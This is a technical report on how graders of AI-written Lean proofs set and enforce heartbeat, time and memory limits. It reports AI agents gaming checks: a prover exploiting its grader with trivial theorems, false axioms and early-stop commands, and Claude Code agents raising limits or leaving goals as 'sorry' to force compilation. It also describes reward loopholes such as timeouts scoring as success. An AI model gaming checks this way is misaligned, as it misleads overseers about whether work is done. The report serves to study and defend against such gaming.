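With the limit at 0, a tactic stuck in a loop runs until it exhausts memory or hits the grader's wall-clock timeout. *h1* (2026), which describes a proving agent of the same name, gives default timeouts of 600 seconds for a snippet of Lean and 1,200 seconds for the agent's working file. If a snippet times out, h1 restarts Lean, sends the model a timeout message and does not run the same command again. If the final check with SafeVerify times out, h1 rejects the proof.

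When the heartbeat limit is turned off, a proof is limited only by the timeout. Heartbeat counts barely vary between runs, but checking time depends on the machine. A valid proof that always failed at the default heartbeat limit may therefore pass on some runs and fail on others if its checking time is close to the timeout.

A grader needs a wall-clock limit even if no model ever changes maxHeartbeats. *Lean-auto* (2025), a paper on connecting Lean to automated provers, reports an experiment that ran Duper, a prover that works inside Lean, with maxHeartbeats set to 65,536. On one theorem from measure theory, Duper used 1,741,174 heartbeats before failing, nearly 27 times the limit. The researchers suspect that Duper had reached code that Lean's deterministic timeout does not control.

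### Raised limits that have no effect

By the rules above, the limit of one billion heartbeats in Robert's file should have replaced the limit of one million on the command line. In October 2025, however, Lean still reported a limit of 200,000. The code that failed was a function definition generated from a description of the RISC-V processor, and the timeout occurred inside a call to `simp`.

Jovan Gerbscheid asked whether Lean might divide the limit by five somewhere. A fifth of a million is 200,000, but that is also the default limit, and dividing by five would not explain what happened to the limit of a billion. Kevin Buzzard and Yury Kudryashov both wanted a minimal example to test, but the discussion ended without one, and nobody found the cause.

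Other reports show how a setting can fail to take effect. Lean compares the heartbeat count with a number stored separately from the option, so the option works only if its value is copied to that number. Lean does this itself for an ordinary file. Topaz (2024), in *maxHeartbeats in ContextInfo.runMetaM*, described a program that called Lean's internals, set the option to 0 and still hit timeouts. Topaz's workaround copies the value explicitly and also records the starting count. Eric Wieser blamed a missing starting count, but withdrew that diagnosis two months later.

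In December 2025 Nicolas Rouquette had trouble raising the limit in doc-gen4, the program that produces documentation for Lean libraries. Lean sometimes generates equations about a definition long after processing it, and saves only certain options for that later work. Rouquette proposed adding maxHeartbeats to those options. Nobody has linked this to Robert's case, though both involve definitions rather than theorems. Developers who build a grader on Lean's internals could lose their own limit in the same way, and can check for this by running a proof that should exceed the limit.

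### Limits in the provers' own headers

Many of the set_option lines in generated proofs come from the prompt. The quick-start example in Goedel-LM's *Goedel Prover V2 32B* asks the model to complete Lean code whose header already sets maxHeartbeats to 0. DeepSeek's published example for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 contains the same line, as does Kim and Yun's training prompt. A model that returns the complete file will normally copy this line with the rest of the header rather than set the limit itself.

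Other systems handle the option differently. The worked examples in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a report on a 560-billion-parameter prover from the Chinese company Meituan, import Mathlib and do not set a heartbeat limit. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. Its published heapsort program and proof total about 2,000 lines, and the header sets the limit to 100,000 heartbeats, half the default. It also sets a separate timeout for an outside solver, whose work does not count toward Lean's heartbeats.

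Setting the limit to 0 removes it, so if the header does this, any positive number the model writes makes the limit stricter. A line that sets the limit to 400,000 would reimpose a limit under such a header, whereas under Lean's default it would double the limit. A researcher who counts set_option lines in a model's output without checking the header would mistake lines copied from the header, and lines that lower the limit, for lines that raise it.

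The header also matters when someone reuses the proof. Setting the limit to 0 removes the heartbeat limit, so the grader can accept a proof that uses 150,000 heartbeats or one that uses 5 million. If a user copies only the theorem, without the header, into a project with default settings, the 5-million-heartbeat proof fails.

### Whether training teaches models to write the line

Models plausibly learn to write the line from prompts with such headers, since it appears before every problem and they repeat it in successful answers. No public experiment seems to have tested this. A researcher could train one copy of a model with the line in its prompts and proofs and another copy without it, then count how often each writes the line when the prompt has no header.

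Reinforcement learning could also spread the line without any such header. Suppose the grader uses the default limit and accepts `set_option` lines. A rollout that includes `set_option maxHeartbeats 0 in` passes whenever the same proof would have passed without it, and can also pass when the proof exceeds the default limit, for example by needing 300,000 heartbeats. The line adds only a few tokens. On theorems with heavy proofs, rollouts that include it would get above-average scores, and GRPO would make it more common. Adding the line is far easier to learn than finishing at 95% of the limit, because the model only has to reproduce one fixed piece of text and doesn't have to estimate how much computation a tactic uses.

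Lean's timeout error includes the set_option command for raising the limit, so a coding agent that follows the error's suggestion will raise the limit on its first attempt, without needing training of either kind.

### Instances in AI-written code

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes how Claude Code made 17,334 tool calls over twelve days to formalise a result from plasma physics. Its section on the agent becoming "lazy" lists setting maxHeartbeats to 800,000 to suppress timeouts instead of simplifying the proof. The paper doesn't give the number of proofs affected.

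The highest published maxHeartbeats value, 12.8 million, comes from Ilin and Nugent's project on Grothendieck's theorem. Between 28 March and 1 April 2026, the agent moved limits back and forth between 200,000 and 12.8 million without producing a stable project. Ilin and Nugent attribute the problem to the separate limit on type-class searches, which proofs about sheaf cohomology kept reaching. Raising maxHeartbeats does not raise that limit, which may be why even a 64-fold increase did not fix the problem. The agent then removed the raised limits and repaired the proofs, and the project kept a permanent rule against going above 200,000.

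These two observations are not independent, because Ilin also wrote the plasma physics study and both projects used Claude Code. The values do resemble human practice, since 800,000 and 12.8 million are the default doubled two and six times, as Morrison's rule for Mathlib recommends. The agent may have learned this from Mathlib's code, or it may have just doubled the limit until the error went away.

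*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* gives figures of 1,600,000 and 250,000 heartbeats for its split proof. These may also be limits that the agents set rather than counts that they measured, since both numbers are round and the first is exactly eight times the default limit.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) is the only source that counts how often generated proofs raise their own heartbeat limit. It covers 57 Lean files written with Claude Code, containing 59,340 lines and 931 theorems and lemmas. The researchers searched all the files for `set_option maxHeartbeats` and found no matches. They conclude that every declaration fits within the default 200,000 heartbeats.

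That conclusion also requires that nobody raised the limit in the project's build settings, which a search of the Lean files would not reveal. The search pattern would also miss a raised limit on type-class searches, because that option's name begins with `synthInstance`. A search of finished files also can't show whether the agent raised limits and later removed them, as happened in Ilin and Nugent's project. Still, the result shows that an agent can write a large body of Lean without leaving raised limits in it. The mathematics may have helped, because sheaf cohomology involves unusually heavy type-class searches.

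The largest releases of 2026 are far bigger than any of these. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code, and Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody seems to have published the heartbeat limits used in either, but a text search of the code would find every raised limit without compiling anything.

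The blogger tried to compile the Fermat proof on an ordinary machine and quickly ran out of memory. It compiled after Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Code on this scale can take a great deal of computing resources to check even if it never raises a limit, because the limit applies to each declaration separately. If the Fermat proof had as many declarations per line as the numerical analysis project, it would have about 275,000 of them, each allowed 200,000 heartbeats.

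### Whether raising the limit is gaming

Raising the heartbeat limit doesn't help a false theorem pass, because the kernel applies the same rules to the proof term whether elaboration took 2,000 heartbeats or 20 million. People raise limits for heavy proofs too, although Mathlib's contributors treat a raised limit as a reason to review the proof.

Published lists of cheating methods reflect this difference. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* sorts the tricks of a prover that had learned to exploit its grader into nine patterns, and raising maxHeartbeats is not one of them. In some patterns, the prover replaced the theorem with a trivial one of the same name or used a command that makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the real theorem. In others, it added a false axiom or redefined a concept that the statement uses. In all nine, the file compiles but the original theorem remains unproved.

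*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) doesn't list raised limits among its evaluation loopholes either. Its examples include extra axioms, `native_decide` (a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel) and a bug in the `apply?` tactic that let invalid proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appear to succeed. It warns that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any verification loophole that increases reward. These lists are weak evidence about how often models raise limits, because the people who compiled them were looking for proofs that Lean should not have accepted, and a valid proof with a raised limit would not have stood out.

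Raising the limit looks most like gaming when the limit is part of the task. Once Ilin and Nugent's agent was told to make the whole project compile at the default limit, raising it would have violated the instructions as clearly as leaving a proof unfinished. Before that, the agent only had to produce proofs that compiled, so raising the limit was legitimate. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* takes a similar view. It calls the agent's shortcuts rational for a system that optimises for successful compilation, and recommends explicit instructions and human supervision. But it lists raised limits alongside goals that the agent marked `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and skipped. These belong in different categories, because `sorry` leaves the theorem unproved.

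Lean's AI formalization leaderboard uses Comparator to verify solutions and explicitly does not try to measure readable code or good Lean practice, so a raised limit seems compatible with its aims. The Lean Refactor Arena scores heartbeats but still lets proofs set maxHeartbeats. According to Cheng, it rejects proofs that contain any other identifier referring to heartbeats. Raising the limit doesn't change a proof's heartbeat count, but code that adjusts the counter itself could falsify the score.

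A benchmark that compares provers by the number of theorems they solve is a harder case. Suppose two models write equally good proofs, but only one routinely adds a line that removes the limit. That model also gets credit for proofs that need 300,000 heartbeats, so its higher score partly reflects a larger budget. Its proofs are all valid, but the comparison is unfair. Giving every submission the same limit, or none, would fix this.

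During training, a proof that raises its own limit can also delay other rollouts. The system that Milikic and colleagues used checks 1,024 proofs per step with 64 copies of Lean, which takes 420 seconds. If the model turned off the heartbeat limit in a tenth of these proofs, and each contained a runaway tactic that the limit would have stopped after 10 seconds, they would run until the 60-second timeout instead. The extra 50 seconds for each of about 102 proofs, spread over the 64 copies, would add about 80 seconds to the step. GRPO would not penalize those rollouts for the delay, because a proof that times out normally gets the same reward as one that runs out of heartbeats.

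A raised limit can even help someone who stores a valid proof for later use, because the proof may still compile if changes to Mathlib make it need more computation.

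## How graders set and enforce resource budgets

A grader that compares provers or stores their proofs needs fixed limits on time, heartbeats and memory, a rule for proofs that exceed those limits, and a way to stop a proof from changing them. Published systems differ on each point, and their descriptions often omit details needed to repeat a check.

### Published budgets

Lean's official leaderboard publishes no resource limits. *Lean Eval*, LeanEval's guide to the underlying benchmark, makes Comparator's verdict the only criterion and mentions no limit on seconds, heartbeats or memory. Comparator's configuration file, as shown on Reservoir, names the theorems, the permitted axioms and an optional second kernel, but has no field for limiting these resources, so whoever runs Comparator has to impose limits from outside. According to LeanEval's *Submit*, resubmitting identical source returns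 the original receipt instead of starting a new check.

CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean, includes a time budget in its main score, which is the share of problems a system solves within 600 seconds.

In the table, a dash means that no figure has been published.

| System | Time limit | Heartbeat limit | Repeat attempts | Hardware | Result of a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
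| Milikic and colleagues, training | 60 s (13 s in one run) | – | – | 64 Lean workers | Penalty of 0.02 |
| Milikic and colleagues, labelled benchmark | 180 s per command | 800,000 | – | 64 workers, 64 cores, 1,008 GiB | No label |
| Milikic and colleagues, miniF2F tests | 180 s | – | – | – | Failure |
| Milikic and colleagues, speed comparison with Kimina | 60 s | – | One | 64 workers, 72 processors | Second attempt |
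| Kim and Yun, main training runs | 15 s | Off | – | – | No reward |
| h1 agent | 600 s per snippet, 1,200 s per file | – | None for the same command | – | Message to the model; rejection at the final check |
| AXLE, public service | Caller's choice, up to a cap | – | After infrastructure failures only | Grows with demand | – |
| AXLE, speed tests | 150 s | – | – | 8 cores, 64 GiB | Counted apart from failures |
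| AXLE, comparison with strict checkers | 600 s | – | – | 16 cores, 128 GiB | Inconclusive |
| *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* | 30 s and 90 s | Does not apply | Up to 20 turns | – | Failure |
| CLEVER | 600 s | – | – | – | Problem unsolved |
| LeanEval | – | – | None for identical source | – | – |

The amount of work a check can do in a fixed number of seconds can vary widely with the machine and how many checks share it. Teams also have different amounts of hardware. Milikic and colleagues used 64 workers, the most readily available to them on a shared university cluster. They note that Kimina-Prover's developers reported using 640 processor cores to check proofs during training, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's developers reported using thousands for proof search. A team with ten times the cores can give slow proofs more time without delaying the rest of the batch.

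Milikic and colleagues also tested their provers under a time limit three times as long as the one used in training. A proof that takes 100 seconds therefore gets no reward in training but counts as a success in the final test. This is fairly safe because a proof that just fits the training limit uses only a third of the test limit on the same hardware. If a team instead trained with 180 seconds and tested with 60, the model could learn styles of proof that are too slow to pass the test.

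An unpublished or altered limit can make scores impossible to compare. The organisers of Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, found that OpenBlock Labs had replaced each task's time limit with a fixed 30 minutes. Most tasks allow 5 minutes, and the change lengthened the limit for 75 tasks. The organisers replaced the company's score with a footnote until the company resubmitted.

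Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that inconsistent version updates and unrecorded changes to Lean benchmarks make results hard to reproduce. LeanEval handles this well because its receipt records the exact version of the benchmark and the submitter's choice of Lean 4.35.0 or a release candidate of 4.36.0. Recording the Lean version matters for proofs close to the heartbeat limit, which may pass under only one of the two.

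### Failure, penalty, no label or retry

Milikic and colleagues re-checked a sample of training rollouts, and their results show how much the treatment of timeouts can change a reported figure. Of the 24,359 rollouts that contained Lean code, about 15,010 passed within 60 seconds and 870 timed out.

| Treatment of the 870 timeouts | Share reported as valid |
|---|---|
| Failure, with or without a small penalty | 61.6% |
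| No label (left out of the total) | 63.9% |
| Retry with 600 s, then failure | 63.5% |

Excluding timeouts gives nearly the same result as the longer check because, in this sample, proofs that timed out were valid nearly as often as the others. That will not hold everywhere. If a prover attempts 100 hard theorems, proves 10, gets 10 wrong and times out on 80, it scores 10% when timeouts count as failures and 50% when the benchmark excludes them.

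Counting a timeout as a failure teaches a model to avoid slow proofs, whether or not they are valid. It is simple and hard to exploit, but a grader with a graded reward has to take care over how it records the failure. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the reward depends on the verifier's list of failed proof obligations, which are the separate facts it must establish about a program. For each category of obligation, the score is

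r = max(0, N − e) ÷ N

where N is the number of obligations the task requires and e is the number of failures the verifier reports. A program with four obligations and one reported failure scores 0.75. If the grader kills the verifier before it reports anything, e is 0 and the formula gives a perfect 1. The researchers point out the same trap for programs that do not compile, and assign those a score of 0. They report timeouts as failures, which avoids the problem as long as the reward code doesn't read an empty list of errors as success.

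A small penalty during training makes a timeout score slightly worse than a wrong answer. Milikic and colleagues subtract 0.02 for a timeout, compared with 0.1 for malformed output, 0.15 for ending a response improperly and 0.5 for output that a filter rejects. GRPO can magnify even a tiny penalty when every other rollout in the group gets the same reward. The penalty isn't part of a benchmark score, which counts only solved problems.

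Leaving timeouts unlabeled avoids punishing valid proofs, but in reinforcement learning it would create a loophole. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, two pass, four are wrong and two time out. If timeouts count as failures, each pass scores +1.73 and each of the other six scores −0.58. If the grader drops the timeouts from the group, each pass scores +1.41, each wrong proof scores −0.71 and the timeouts get no score. A model that can't find a proof would then do better to write a tactic that never finishes than a wrong proof that Lean rejects quickly.

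Milikic and colleagues excluded timeouts only from the data that trained and tested their verdict-predicting models, where the prover could not exploit the exclusion. The published accuracy of those models therefore covers only programs that Lean finished checking. Timeouts made up about 0.5% of the candidates collected for the benchmark, so including them could hardly have changed the accuracy.

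Timeouts do not affect correctness scores in Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress*, a public comparison of Lean proof-checking kernels. A checker that exceeds a test's time limit counts as having declined the test, and declined tests are left out of the score. This suits a comparison where accepting a false proof is the worst error. A checker could improve its correctness score by timing out on difficult tests, but the ranking limits the benefit. Checkers that don't complete the Mathlib test rank below otherwise equal ones that do, and the number of declined tests breaks remaining ties.

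A retry helps most when the machine was briefly overloaded. In the noise model used earlier, a proof with a median time of 57 seconds passes a 60-second limit about 85% of the time with one attempt and 98% with two. But a second attempt also raises the pass rate of a proof with a median of 63 seconds, from about 16% to 30%. In training, retries would weaken the incentive that timing noise gives a model to write proofs that finish well within the limit.

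Retrying with a longer limit gives a more reliable verdict but takes more compute. The 870 re-checks under a 600-second limit took at most 145 hours of worker time, or about 2.3 hours on 64 workers. The sample is as large as 24 training steps, so re-checking would add at most 5.7 minutes per step. Checking already took 7 minutes per step, so a team might reasonably re-check timeouts for a final evaluation but not during training.

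AXLE automatically retries a request when a worker crashes or the network fails, which Xin and colleagues describe as infrastructure failures. But a proof can itself cause a crash, for example by using too much memory. Unless the grader records why each attempt ended, a memory-heavy proof may get extra attempts that a merely slow one does not.

LeanEval's *lean-eval-leaderboard*, which describes the log of results, states that a solved problem stays on the official leaderboard even if the same user later fails it. The rule against re-running identical source prevents the simplest retries, but a submitter could probably get a new run by changing a comment. Each owner can have at most four active submissions, but this rule doesn't limit how many they make over time. If the service has a time limit, a proof that usually exceeds it could therefore earn a permanent place on the leaderboard after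 one fast run.

### Keeping a proof within its limits

A grader can most easily start by checking the text of the submission. A `set_option` line in a proof overrides the grader's own, so the grader can either reject any submission that contains one or overwrite the value. Rejection is simple but discards valid proofs that only repeat the header or lower the limit. Overwriting keeps those proofs, but a rule that picks the smaller of the two values would turn the limit off whenever the model writes `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, because Lean treats 0 as no limit. To enforce the separate limit on type-class searches, the grader also has to check `synthInstance.maxHeartbeats`.

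The pre-checks that Milikic and colleagues list reject `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `constant`, `opaque` and `unsafe`, as well as programs longer than 262,144 characters. The list does not include `set_option`. Two complete programs printed in the paper set the heartbeat limit with the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 800000`, just below the import. If the grader set the limit only this way, a submission could have raised it with a later `set_option` line.

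That inference rests on a printed list and two examples. The code may contain a check that the paper leaves out, and no one has reported a submission that raised the limit. Even if one had, the 180-second timeout would have stopped a runaway proof. The benchmark programs are public, so searching them for a second maxHeartbeats line would show whether any of them raised the limit.

AXLE's strict checker, verify_proof, has a similar gap. Xin and colleagues list four grounds for rejecting a proof: `sorry`, extra axioms, a changed statement and unsafe code. None of these concerns heartbeats. The omission is reasonable for a service that judges whether a proof is valid and limits requests by time.

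Searching the text can't catch everything, because Lean lets a file define its own commands and tactics. Milikic and colleagues state that their pre-checks allow such definitions. This code can change the heartbeat limit while it runs, without any `set_option` line. A heartbeat limit therefore works well against ordinary proofs, but a firm limit on code written to escape it has to come from outside Lean.

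The grader can run each submission in its own process, as AXLE does. Settings and definitions from one proof then cannot affect the next, and a crash stops only the proof that caused it. The heartbeat limit can itself cause a crash. In the case Macbeth reported in 2023, Lean's server failed to catch a heartbeat timeout and crashed. In a shared process, a failure like that could also end the checks of unrelated proofs. Isolation makes each check slightly slower.

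The operating system can cap threads and memory. The number of threads affects how much computation a time limit allows. In 60 seconds, a proof running on eight cores can use up to 480 seconds of processor time, while a proof confined to one core can use only 60. *Nonexistence of a Strongly Regular Graph with Parameters (266, 45, 0, 9)* (Akiyama, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of such caps. The project is a large Lean proof, written mostly by AI models, that a certain kind of highly symmetric network cannot exist.

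Akiyama's build passes an option to each Lean process that limits it to one thread. To limit how many processes run at once, the build also sets the environment variable LEAN_NUM_THREADS to 8. The Linux command `taskset` then restricts the whole build to eight physical cores. The build caps memory at 32 GiB, with no swap space, using control groups (cgroups), a Linux feature that limits and measures what a group of processes uses. If swap were allowed, a proof that exceeded its memory could continue very slowly from disk, and the grader would record a timeout when the real cause was memory.

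| Akiyama's measurements | Building the proof | Independent kernel check |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 884 s | 24 s |
| Peak memory of the group | 3.68 GiB | 1.81 GiB |
| Largest single process | 3.85 GiB | 1.81 GiB |
| Memory cap for the group | 32 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Out-of-memory events | 0 | 0 |

The build used about a ninth of its overall memory cap, but its largest Lean process measured about 96% of the separate 4,096-megabyte cap on each process. That cap and the measurement may not count the same memory. Akiyama notes that even the process and group measurements need not agree, which is why the largest process can appear bigger than the whole group. Still, a build can be far below one memory limit and close to another, just as a file can have plenty of time left while one declaration is about to run out of heartbeats.

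Akiyama also warns that a declared quota is evidence of enforcement only if the system component that applies it is active. On a machine without memory control, the same command might run with no effective cap, and no one could tell from the proof's verdict.

A separate program has to stop the proof when its time is up, because Lean checks the heartbeat count only at certain points and cannot be relied on to stop itself. The *Caveats* documentation for lean-bench, a tool that times Lean code, describes a parent program that starts the code as a child process and kills it at the time limit. The tool needs no outside timeout command and works on Linux, macOS and Windows.

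Killing one process may leave others running. Comparator, for example, builds and exports files in separate sandboxed processes, so a grader that wraps it in a timeout should stop all of them. Otherwise, any left running can keep using the CPU and slow the next proof. Killing a process can also discard messages about declarations that Lean had already checked, and the next proof has to wait while a new process loads Mathlib.

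### Testing the enforcement code

A Lean update can break a grader's handling of timeouts even when nobody changes the grader. *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0* (Qian, 2024) describes an evaluation of a proof-search program on thousands of test cases. Each case was allowed 51,200 heartbeats, about a quarter of the default, while the evaluation as a whole was meant to have practically no limit. If a case timed out, the program was supposed to catch the error and continue.

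Under Lean 4.13.0, a short version of the program caught the timeout. Under 4.14.0, the same code stopped with an error after reaching the maximum of 51,200 heartbeats. Henrik Böving replied that catching heartbeat errors now requires a special function, `tryCatchRuntimeEx`, and Qian confirmed that this worked. Eric Wieser traced the change to a bug fix in Lean. Keeping these errors separate is useful because a tactic that tries one method after another should not mistake running out of heartbeats for an ordinary failed attempt.

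Qian could see that something was wrong because the program aborted. Other errors in this kind of code are easier to miss. In the posted example, both before and after the correction, the error handler surrounds the whole loop of 100 cases, so the first timeout would end the loop and leave the remaining cases untested. The example was shortened, and the full evaluation may have been written differently. But a grader with this structure would report a wrong score without raising an error, and the score would depend on where the first timeout occurred in the list.

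Qian's code also sets the limit in ordinary Lean code, so a filter that looks only for `set_option` would not notice it.

Running a small set of submissions with known outcomes would reveal most of these faults. The team should rerun the set after every change to Lean, the grader or the machine.

| Test submission | Correct result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof that uses 90% of the heartbeat limit | Pass | A limit set too low, or a count that includes earlier work |
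| Valid proof that uses 110% of the limit | Timeout | A limit that never took effect |
| The same proof with its own limit set to 0 | Rejection or timeout | A submission can override the grader |
| Endless loop followed by an easy proof | Timeout, then pass | The grader stops or skips cases after a timeout |
| Endless loop that allocates almost nothing | Killed at the time limit | The grader relies on heartbeats alone |
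| Proof that needs more memory than the cap | Memory failure | A declared cap that the system does not apply |

After an update to Lean or Mathlib, someone should remeasure the heartbeats of the 90% and 110% proofs before deciding that the grader is at fault.

### Finding near-limit proofs

The easiest method is to record the resources each proof used alongside its verdict. A grader already measures elapsed time, and cgroups report peak memory. Heartbeats take more effort to record because Lean's counting tool turns off the limit and parallel elaboration while it counts. The grader should store the smallest margin of any declaration as well as the total for the file. If 29 lemmas in a file use 20,000 heartbeats each and another uses 195,000, the smallest margin of 1.03 shows that one lemma came close to the 200,000 limit, which the total of 775,000 does not show.

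Lean Refactor Arena already looks for proofs that use many heartbeats, because they leave more to improve. A training dataset could use the same measurement to mark proofs that may need attention after an update. The main objection is that a recorded margin applies only to the versions and hardware used to measure it.

A grader can also re-run every proof that passed close to the time limit. Suppose it selects proofs that took more than 80% of a 60-second limit, runs each five more times and keeps those that pass at least three times. With the 5% timing noise assumed earlier, this keeps about 97% of proofs with a median run time of 57 seconds and about 3% of those with a median of 63. Requiring all five runs to pass would remove nearly all of the 63-second proofs, but also more than half of the 57-second ones.

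The time that re-runs add depends on how many proofs come close to the limit, a number no training study has published. If 2% of a batch of 1,024 did, five re-runs of each would add about 85 seconds on 64 workers. That is a lot during training, where scoring the whole batch takes 420 seconds, but acceptable for a dataset that people will use for years. The re-runs should happen at different times, since a machine overloaded for all five would produce five slow results. Re-runs do not help with a heartbeat limit.

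Another option is to accept proofs under a tighter budget than the published one. With a published limit of 60 seconds, for example, the grader could accept only proofs that finish in 48. Some proofs that usually take longer than 48 seconds will still pass by luck, but with 5% noise they are unlikely to be much slower. A proof with a median time of about 54 seconds has only a 1% chance of finishing within 48, and it would still pass the 60-second limit 98% of the time. Similarly, accepting only proofs that use at most 160,000 heartbeats leaves room for 25% growth before they reach the default limit.

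This method needs no extra runs and makes checking faster, but it rejects valid proofs that take between 48 and 60 seconds. In training, it could also cause the same harm that Milikic and colleagues saw when they cut their limit to 13 seconds. A team can avoid this harm by rewarding proofs under the full limit and applying the tighter one only when it selects proofs to publish. Choosing a margin of 1.1, 1.25 or 2 involves the same trade-off that Mathlib's contributors debated.

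Testing on a slower machine resembles using a tighter limit. If the second machine takes 25% longer, its 60-second limit corresponds to 48 seconds on the first. A slower machine can also expose delays that do not grow with the proof, such as slow loading from disk. The team first has to time a fixed set of proofs on both machines to learn how much slower the second one is. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* likewise limits comparisons to results from the same round, because timings depend on the machine that ran it. A full second run doubles the computation, but a random sample would be enough to estimate how many verdicts change.

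Graders can test heartbeat margins by rerunning proofs on a newer version of Lean and Mathlib; running them on a slower machine gives almost no information about those margins. Graders should keep the error messages, because a proof that fails after an update may have run out of heartbeats or may simply refer to a renamed lemma.

### Counted budgets in Z3, Dafny and F*

Other verification tools offer limits based on counted work. Z3, the SMT solver behind many of them, keeps a resource count as it runs, and its `rlimit` option stops a query when the count reaches a chosen value. Like heartbeats, this count depends far less on machine speed than elapsed time does. Heartbeats and Z3's count measure different operations, so there is no fixed conversion between them. A new version of Z3 can also change the count for the same query.

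Dafny passes a resource limit to Z3, and programmers can set that limit for the whole program or for a single method. F*, which verifies programs in a similar way, has a `--z3rlimit` option that users can change partway through a file. Both allow local exceptions much as Lean's `set_option` does, so a grader for AI-written Dafny or F* would have to decide whether to permit them.

These tools go further than Lean in testing whether a proof is stable. Dafny's `measure-complexity` command can verify each proof several times with different random seeds, which change the solver's search but not the program, and report the resources each run used. A proof that succeeds with only some seeds is fragile. One that always succeeds but whose resource count varies widely is also fragile, though less so.

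F* can repeat a query either to get it accepted or to check that it succeeds reliably. With `--retry`, F* accepts the query as soon as one attempt succeeds. With `--quake 3/5`, it requires at least three successes out of five. If a query succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, F* would accept it 83% of the time with `--retry` and five attempts, but only 16% of the time with `--quake 3/5`. A team might use `--retry` to finish a proof today, but should prefer `--quake` if it has to maintain the proof.

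Repeating runs with different random seeds multiplies the checking time, and the results may not predict the effect of a solver update. Lean has no general equivalent of this test because most of its tactics do not use a random seed and do almost exactly the same work on each run. A comparable test for Lean would have to vary something else, such as which parts of Mathlib the file imports. Van Doorn's polynomial example took about 127 times as long with all of Mathlib imported, which suggests that varying the imports could expose some fragile proofs before an update does.
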